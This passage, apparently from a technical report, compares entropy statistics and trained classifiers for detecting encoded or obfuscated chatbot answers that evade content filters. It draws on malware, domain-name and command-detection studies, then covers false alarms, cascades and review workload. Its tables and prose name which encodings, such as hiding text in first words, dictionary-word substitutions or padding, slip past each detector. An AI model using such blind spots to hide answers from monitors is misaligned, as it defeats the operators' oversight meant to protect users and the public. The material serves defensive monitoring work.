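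| Base64 | Index of coincidence detects it, entropy often misses it (R) | Mixed results (M) | Detects (M) | Detects if trained on it (R) |
| Hexadecimal | High-entropy rule misses it (R) | Unclear (R) | Probably detects (R) | Detects if trained on it (R) |
| Binary | Low-entropy rule detects it (R) | May miss (R) | Detects (M) | Detects if trained on it (R) |
| Caesar shift | Misses (R) | Probably detects (R) | Detects (M) | Detects (M) |
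| Random letter substitution | Misses (R) | Probably detects (R) | Probably detects (R) | Detects (M) |
| Reversed order | Misses (R) | Probably detects (R) | Detects (M) | Detects (M) |
| Leetspeak | Mostly misses (R) | Probably detects (R) | Detects (M) | Depends on training (R) |
| Hidden in first words | Misses (R) | Misses (R) | Misses (R) | Probably misses (R) |
| Very short strings | Entropy mostly misses (M) | Unreliable (R) | Works down to about three tokens (M) | Varies by classifier (M) |
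| Encoded fragment in plain text | Misses without windows (R) | Windows help (R) | Windows help (M, one example) | Depends on training (R) |
| Ordinary text in other languages | Few false alarms in alphabetic scripts (R) | Flags Zulu (M) | Flags Chinese and Arabic (R) | Depends on negative examples (R) |
| Source code | Some false alarms (R) | Unclear (R) | Close to the threshold (M) | Depends on negative examples (R) |

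The results for trained classifiers on ciphers and reversed text come from Artley and Mehdiyev's BERT model, which was trained on the same kinds of cipher it was tested on. For short strings, the results for entropy and for trained classifiers come from tests on internet domain names.

The most common entry in the last column is some version of "depends on training". This dependence is a weakness when the developer has left a scheme out of the training data, but it lets the developer reduce false alarms on ordinary text by adding negative examples such as Python scripts and Polish prose. A developer who relies on entropy alone can only move the threshold.

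### Direct comparisons

Few researchers have tested both approaches on the same data, and the clearest comparisons come from computer security. Attackers disguise malicious scripts to get them past antivirus software, for example by writing `"h" + "ttp"` so that a search for "http" finds nothing. In *Revoke-Obfuscation* (2017), Bohannon and Holmes studied such disguises in PowerShell, a scripting language built into Windows. They gathered about 408,000 scripts, mostly from GitHub, and assembled a labeled set of 5,674 clean and 5,590 obfuscated ones.

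Their statistical method compares a script's character frequencies with the average for ordinary scripts. If a and b are the two lists of frequencies, their cosine similarity is

sim(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

The similarity equals 1 when the proportions are identical and falls as they diverge. Bohannon and Holmes treated a similarity below 0.8 as suspicious. Of the scripts this rule flagged, 89% were obfuscated, but it found only 37% of the obfuscated scripts.

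Bohannon and Holmes's trained classifier computes 4,098 features of each script, multiplies each by a learned weight, adds the results and converts the sum to a probability. It reached 96% accuracy, and they report that it missed about a tenth as many obfuscated scripts as the character-frequency rule and raised half as many false alarms. If both tests had the same mix of scripts as the labeled set, the two methods compare roughly as follows.

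| Method | True positive rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Character frequencies | 37% | 4.5% |
| Trained classifier | 94% | 2% |

These numbers probably overstate the gap somewhat. The 0.8 threshold came from informal experiments on a smaller collection, while the classifier's weights came from the labeled scripts themselves. In addition, three automatic tools produced about three-quarters of the obfuscated scripts, and Bohannon and Holmes divided the data at random, so the classifier had already been trained on output from every tool in the test. But whatever the threshold, an attacker can defeat the character-frequency rule by padding a script with comments until its character frequencies look normal.

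A comparison on domain names is less favorable to trained classifiers. Criminals generate thousands of website names by computer so that the rest still work when one is blocked. *Gravity Falls* (Wong and Hastings, 2026) tested four existing detectors on such names, taken from phishing text messages sent between 2022 and 2025, with 3,000 names from each year's campaign. Two of the detectors are trained neural networks. The other two use statistics; one is based on entropy, and Exp0se combines entropy with fixed rules about consonants and length. The table gives the share of hostile names that each detector flagged.

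| Detector | Random letters (2022) | Joined dictionary words (2023) | Delivery themes (2024) | Toll and fine themes (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 5.0% | 0.7% | 6.9% | 0.2% |
| Exp0se rules | 91.7% | 1.5% | 39.8% | 46.7% |
| LSTM network | 0.2% | 0.4% | 6.4% | 10.8% |
| DGAD network | 91.2% | 4.4% | 0.2% | 0.6% |

On random letters, the hand-written rules did as well as the better of the two networks, while the other caught almost nothing. All four detectors failed on dictionary words, which resemble the agreed substitutions and hidden messages that defeat text filters. The table leaves out false alarms, so a detector that flagged every name would have scored 100%. The entropy result may also understate how well the method works, because Wong and Hastings took their letter probabilities from popular domain names instead of from each string. Some of the detectors are old, and a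 network trained on recent names could do much better.

Lee, Jung and Jeong (2026), in *DRIFT*, trained such a network on domain names from 2017 to 2019 and tested it on names from 2020 to 2025. It missed 5.2% of the machine-generated names overall and 14.4% of those from 83 families of generating programs absent from its training data. Three other trained detectors missed more of the unfamiliar families. This network is clearly stronger than the two that Wong and Hastings tested, but its miss rate on new families is still nearly three times its overall rate.

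### Disguises from unfamiliar tools

Classifiers for obfuscated programs also lose accuracy when the data changes. *An Empirical Study of Code Obfuscation Practices in the Google Play Store* (2025) describes classifiers that identify the tool used to obfuscate an Android app. Their accuracy averaged 99% on test apps similar to the training data, but 88% and 80% on two collections with a different mix of apps.

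Other security classifiers are trained to detect malicious behavior rather than obfuscation, and they can perform much worse on disguised input. In *SENTINEL*, Shoeb, Hasan and colleagues (2026) trained several models to recognize malicious Windows commands, then tested them on 250 commands disguised in eight ways, including Base64, inserted whitespace and random capitalization.

| Model | Accuracy on ordinary validation data | Accuracy on disguised commands |
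|---|---|---|
| Weighted word counts | 98.7% | 66.0% |
| BERT | 99.3% | 72.0% |
| BERT trained with obfuscated examples | 99.2% | 86.0% |
| SENTINEL, which also reads single characters | 99.4% | 91.2% |

The validation scores are less impressive than they look because about 94% of the validation commands were harmless, so approving every command would have scored about 94%. Training on obfuscated examples recovered about half of the performance BERT had lost.

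*Byte by Byte* (2025) reports a larger effect for a detector of scripts that track web users by the peculiarities of their browsers. The detector was 55.0% accurate on scripts that the researchers had disguised again with a common JavaScript tool. Its accuracy rose to 89.1% on new scripts after they added examples from that tool to the training data, so the higher figure measures performance on a tool the detector had been trained on.

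Obfuscation hinders detectors of malicious code, but it is the signal that detectors of obfuscation look for. In *Bridging Expert Reasoning and LLM Detection* (2026), an obfuscation tool replaced names in malicious Python packages with random 32-character strings, raising the names' entropy from 2.8 to 4.9. Classifiers trained to detect malicious packages lost between 7 and 23 percentage points of accuracy, partly because the new values fell outside the range of their training data. The same change would have helped a classifier that looked for random names. Similarly, BERT recognized ciphers with 99% accuracy in Artley and Mehdiyev's test but struggled to recognize malicious intent in disguised commands.

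A classifier's high score on a random split gives little information about how well it recognizes unfamiliar disguises. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated Obfuscated XSS Payloads for Machine Learning-Based Detection*, Gabbireddy and Saha (2026) trained a random forest to recognize code that attackers insert into web pages. The classifier used sequences of three to five characters from 37,605 samples and reached 99.87% accuracy on a random fifth of them. Adding obfuscated examples written by a language model did not improve the classifier. However, these examples were a tiny part of the data, and most of the language model's attempts did not work as attacks, so the result does not show that varied training examples are useless. Gabbireddy and Saha did not test the classifier on disguises from a tool left out of training.

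### How far scripts resemble a model's answers

An obfuscated script has to undo its own obfuscation to run, so it contains commands for doing this, such as those that join fragments of text, and a classifier can learn to look for them. A chatbot's encoded answer needs no such commands because the user does the decoding. Scripts also follow a strict grammar, which let Bohannon and Holmes count operators, variables and types of command separately, while English prose has no features that are as easy to measure.

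Attackers who disguise scripts also tend to use a few public tools, while a chatbot user can invent a code in one sentence. For these reasons, 96% is probably an optimistic estimate of a similar classifier's accuracy on a model's answers. The loss of accuracy on unfamiliar tools seems more likely to carry over, because it comes from relying on patterns in the training data, not from anything peculiar to scripts.

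Like encoded answers, domain names contain no decoding commands, but they are very short. A coded answer long enough to explain something dangerous would give a classifier far more evidence than a domain name of seven random letters.

### False alarms when evasion is rare

Suppose that one response in 100,000 is an encoded evasion, and that a filter has a true positive rate of 99% and a false positive rate of 0.5%. In 100,000 responses, it catches the one evasion 99% of the time and flags about 500 of the 99,999 others. About 505 false alarms therefore accompany each true detection. If π is the share of evasions, t the true positive rate and f the false positive rate, the share of flags that are correct is

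πt / (πt + (1 − π)f)

The table keeps π at 1 in 100,000 and t at 99%. The value of π is only an illustration, since the real rate depends on the service and its users.

| False positive rate | False alarms per 100,000 responses | False alarms per true detection | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,000 | 1,010 | 0.1% |
| 0.5% | 500 | 505 | 0.2% |
| 0.05% | 50 | 51 | 1.9% |
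| 0.01% | 10 | 10 | 9% |
| 0.001% | 1 | 1 | 50% |

The false positive rate matters far more here than the last percentage point of detection. Raising the true positive rate from 99% to 100% reduces false alarms per detection from 505 to 500, while cutting the false positive rate by 90% reduces them to 51. Developers should therefore compare classifiers by their true positive rates at the same very low false positive rate.

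Such rates are hard to measure. Shoeb and colleagues report that at a false positive rate of 0.1%, SENTINEL caught 81.8% of malicious commands (54 of 66) and BERT caught 69.7% (46 of 66). But the validation set had only about 990 harmless commands, so 0.1% is a single false alarm. Gabbireddy and Saha's classifier raised no false alarms on roughly 4,800 harmless samples, but its true rate could still be about 0.06%, or 60 false alarms per 100,000. To show with 95% confidence that a filter's rate is below 0.001%, a developer would need to test it on about 300,000 ordinary texts without a false alarm.

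A filter's alarms are more often correct when evasion is more common. Among users whom an operator already suspects, perhaps one response in 100 is an evasion. About two in three alarms from the filter with a 0.5% false positive rate would then be correct.

### Legitimate encoded text

Even a perfect encoding classifier would raise alarms about innocent users, because it flags harmless encoded text too. If one response in 1,000 contains legitimate encoded text, the perfect classifier flags 100 of these for every evasion in the example. Better training on the same labeling rule cannot lower that number, so the operator needs another way to distinguish legitimate encoded text from evasion.

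| Legitimate text | What may identify it |
|---|---|
| An image in Base64 | A PNG image normally begins with `iVBORw0KGgo`, which decodes to the format's signature |
| A cryptographic key or certificate | A standard header such as `-----BEGIN PUBLIC KEY-----` |
| A hash | A fixed length, such as 64 hexadecimal characters for SHA-256 |
| A cipher puzzle or a hidden spoiler | It decodes to something harmless |
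| A cryptography lesson | The original text usually appears beside the ciphertext |

None of these clues is enough to exempt a text automatically, because an attacker can ask the model to put a key's header above a coded recipe or to split the recipe into strings of 64 characters. Checking that an encoded image decodes to a valid picture is harder to evade than checking its first characters.

Measured rates for these cases in chatbot traffic are hard to find. The nearest evidence comes from programs that search source code for passwords and keys left there by mistake. According to *Secret Breach Detection in Source Code with Large Language Models* (2025), traditional programs of this kind, which use entropy and fixed text patterns, often raise many false alarms because they ignore context. Source code contains many random-looking strings that are not secret, and a filter for encoded answers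 would have to process the same kinds of strings when users ask for programming help.

Evidence on other languages is also thin, but the perplexity filter that flagged 95% of requests in Zulu suggests that false alarms may be a problem. Lee and colleagues' network misclassified the domain name `hexieshaanxi`, a legitimate Chinese name in Latin letters, as machine-generated. It also flagged a Serbian transport company's acronym, `jgpnis`, and three-letter domain names such as `hat`.

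An overall false positive rate would barely reflect a problem that affects only a small group of users. Developers therefore need to measure the rate separately for each major language and for groups, such as programmers, who often handle encoded text.

A classifier's false positive rate can also change after release. The rate for the network that Lee and colleagues trained rose from 3.3% on names from 2020 to 9.7% on names from 2025, and most of the other detectors they compared showed a similar rise. They attribute the rise to new fashions in naming, but their yearly collection of ordinary names also shrank from about 15.6 million in 2022 to 1.9 million in 2024, so a change in the data may explain part of it. In either case, a threshold that was right at release may need adjusting later. A chatbot filter's false positive rate could similarly rise as users take up new programming languages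 and file formats.

### Statistics as inputs to a classifier

Developers can combine the two approaches, most simply by giving the statistics to a trained classifier as input features. Bohannon and Holmes included entropy and character frequencies among their 4,098 features. *DONAPI* (2024), a detector of malicious JavaScript packages, uses the entropy of names in the code as one of 25 features in a random forest that recognizes obfuscation.

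A classifier can interpret a statistic in light of other features, which a fixed threshold cannot do. For example, the Base64 version of the cat sentence and the first-words paragraph both have an entropy of 4.25 bits, which is high for the 28-character Base64 string but unremarkable for the 158-character paragraph. A classifier that receives both entropy and length can learn the difference.

### A cheap signal first

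A second design is a cascade, in which a test that needs little computation screens every text and passes suspicious ones to a classifier that needs more. *Command & Control (C2) Traffic Detection Via Algorithm Generated Domain (Dga) Classification* (2025) recommends this design for domain names. It treats entropy as a useful first check for obvious cases and finds that a trained network is necessary to reduce false alarms and catch names made of dictionary words. The study on leaked keys uses fixed text patterns to find candidates and a language model to classify them. With a fine-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B, this method reached an F1 score of 0.985.

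If a cascade flags only texts that both stages consider suspicious, and the stages make independent errors, their rates multiply:

t = t₁t₂ and f = f₁f₂

Suppose the first stage passes on 99% of evasions and 10% of ordinary responses, and the second, as in the earlier example, catches 99% of evasions and flags 0.5% of ordinary responses. Together they catch about 98% of evasions and flag 0.05% of ordinary responses. False alarms per true detection fall from 505 to about 51.

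Noumi, Nowshin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Security*, point out that this benefit disappears when the errors of the two stages are correlated. If the first stage also flags every harmless text that the second stage flags, the cascade still raises 500 false alarms per 100,000 responses. Two filters that read the same text are likely to make correlated errors. A hash, for example, has few characters per token and may also look like encrypted data to a trained classifier. A second stage that uses different information, such as the prompt or the model's activations, should help more. Cunningham and colleagues found signs of this when they combined a linear probe with a separate classifier, since the two appeared to pick up different evidence.

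A cascade also cannot catch an evasion that its first stage misses. If characters per token is the only screen, messages with reversed word order or innocent-looking substitutions never reach the trained classifier. Developers therefore set the first threshold low. For their two-stage system, Cunningham and colleagues chose a threshold that flagged the vast majority of known attacks and sent about 10% of traffic to the second stage. The first classifier took about a third as much compute to run as the second, so the two together used about 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 times as much as running the second on everything. The first accounted for 77% of that total.

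The first stage can also settle clear cases in both directions. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* describes a cascade in which a probe decides alone when its score is below a low threshold or above a high one, and a prompted language model decides the cases in between. Moving the thresholds apart sends more cases to the language model, which costs more. With this design, a harmless image encoded in Base64 could score so high that it is blocked without reaching the language model, which would have cleared it. An operator could avoid this by letting the first stage approve texts but not block them.

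### After a flag

How many false alarms an operator can tolerate depends on what each one costs. Let B be the benefit of catching an evasion and C the cost of a false alarm, in the same units. A filter does more good than harm when

f < πtB / ((1 − π)C)

If one input in 100,000 is an evasion and the classifier catches 99% of evasions, the highest acceptable false positive rate is about 0.1% when catching an evasion is worth 100 false alarms, and about 10% when it is worth 10,000. Nobody can precisely measure the benefit of blocking an answer about nerve agents, but an operator can greatly reduce the harm from each false alarm by choosing a milder response to flagged inputs.

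Of the possible responses to a flag, blocking the answer harms an innocent user most, so the classifiers that refuse requests on Claude run at rates of around 0.1% or less. A flag that only triggers another automatic check can be much more frequent, as in the two-stage system, where the rate is 10%. Bohannon and Holmes likewise offered a second, broader version of their classifier for investigating a suspected break-in. It found nearly 90% of scripts an analyst might consider unusual, at a false positive rate of 5%, which they thought reasonable because malicious scripts are more likely in that situation.

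Decoding the text and checking it again works well for common encodings. Software can quickly try Base64, hexadecimal, binary, reversal and all 25 Caesar shifts, keep whatever reads like language, and pass it to an ordinary content filter. A false alarm then does little harm, because a soup recipe in Base64 still reaches the user after a short delay.

This works less well on harder obfuscation. Morales, Pastrana and Tapiador (2026), in *Benchmarking Large Language Models for IoC Recovery under Adversarial Code Obfuscation*, hid internet addresses in 336 JavaScript programs and asked commercial language models to find them. The models did well when the programs used Base64 or meaningless variable names, but much worse when they used encryption, even though the programs contained the key and the decryption instructions. Security software can instead run such programs and watch what they do,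 as *DONAPI* does with packages that its classifier labels as obfuscated. But an encoded answer from a chatbot does nothing when run, so decoding is the only way to find out what it means.

The operator also needs a rule for text that nobody can decode. Treating all of it as harmful would block every hash and encryption key, but treating it as harmless would let through the best-disguised answers. Noumi and colleagues describe this second mistake in automated security tests, where counting a response as a failed attack whenever the grader could not evaluate it hides the most evasive and most severe attacks. One compromise is to ask the model for the same answer in plain language, which is little trouble for a programmer but defeats the purpose of a secret code.

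Manually reviewing 5,000 flags a day (0.05% of ten million responses) at three minutes each would take 250 hours, or the full working day of about 31 people. Shoeb and colleagues report a similar problem with an anomaly detector in their system, which flags about 5% of harmless commands. In a large company this would produce thousands of alerts a day, so they recommend the detector only as an optional aid to analysts, with a separately chosen threshold.

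Reviewing accounts instead of single responses reduces reviewers' workload. If 0.05% of responses trigger false alarms at random, only about 0.12% of users with 100 responses will have two or more false alarms, while someone who holds a long encoded conversation will trigger many alarms. But false alarms aren't random. A programmer who embeds images in web pages may trigger one every day, and a reviewer who has cleared that account needs a way to record the reason without exempting all of the programmer's later activity.
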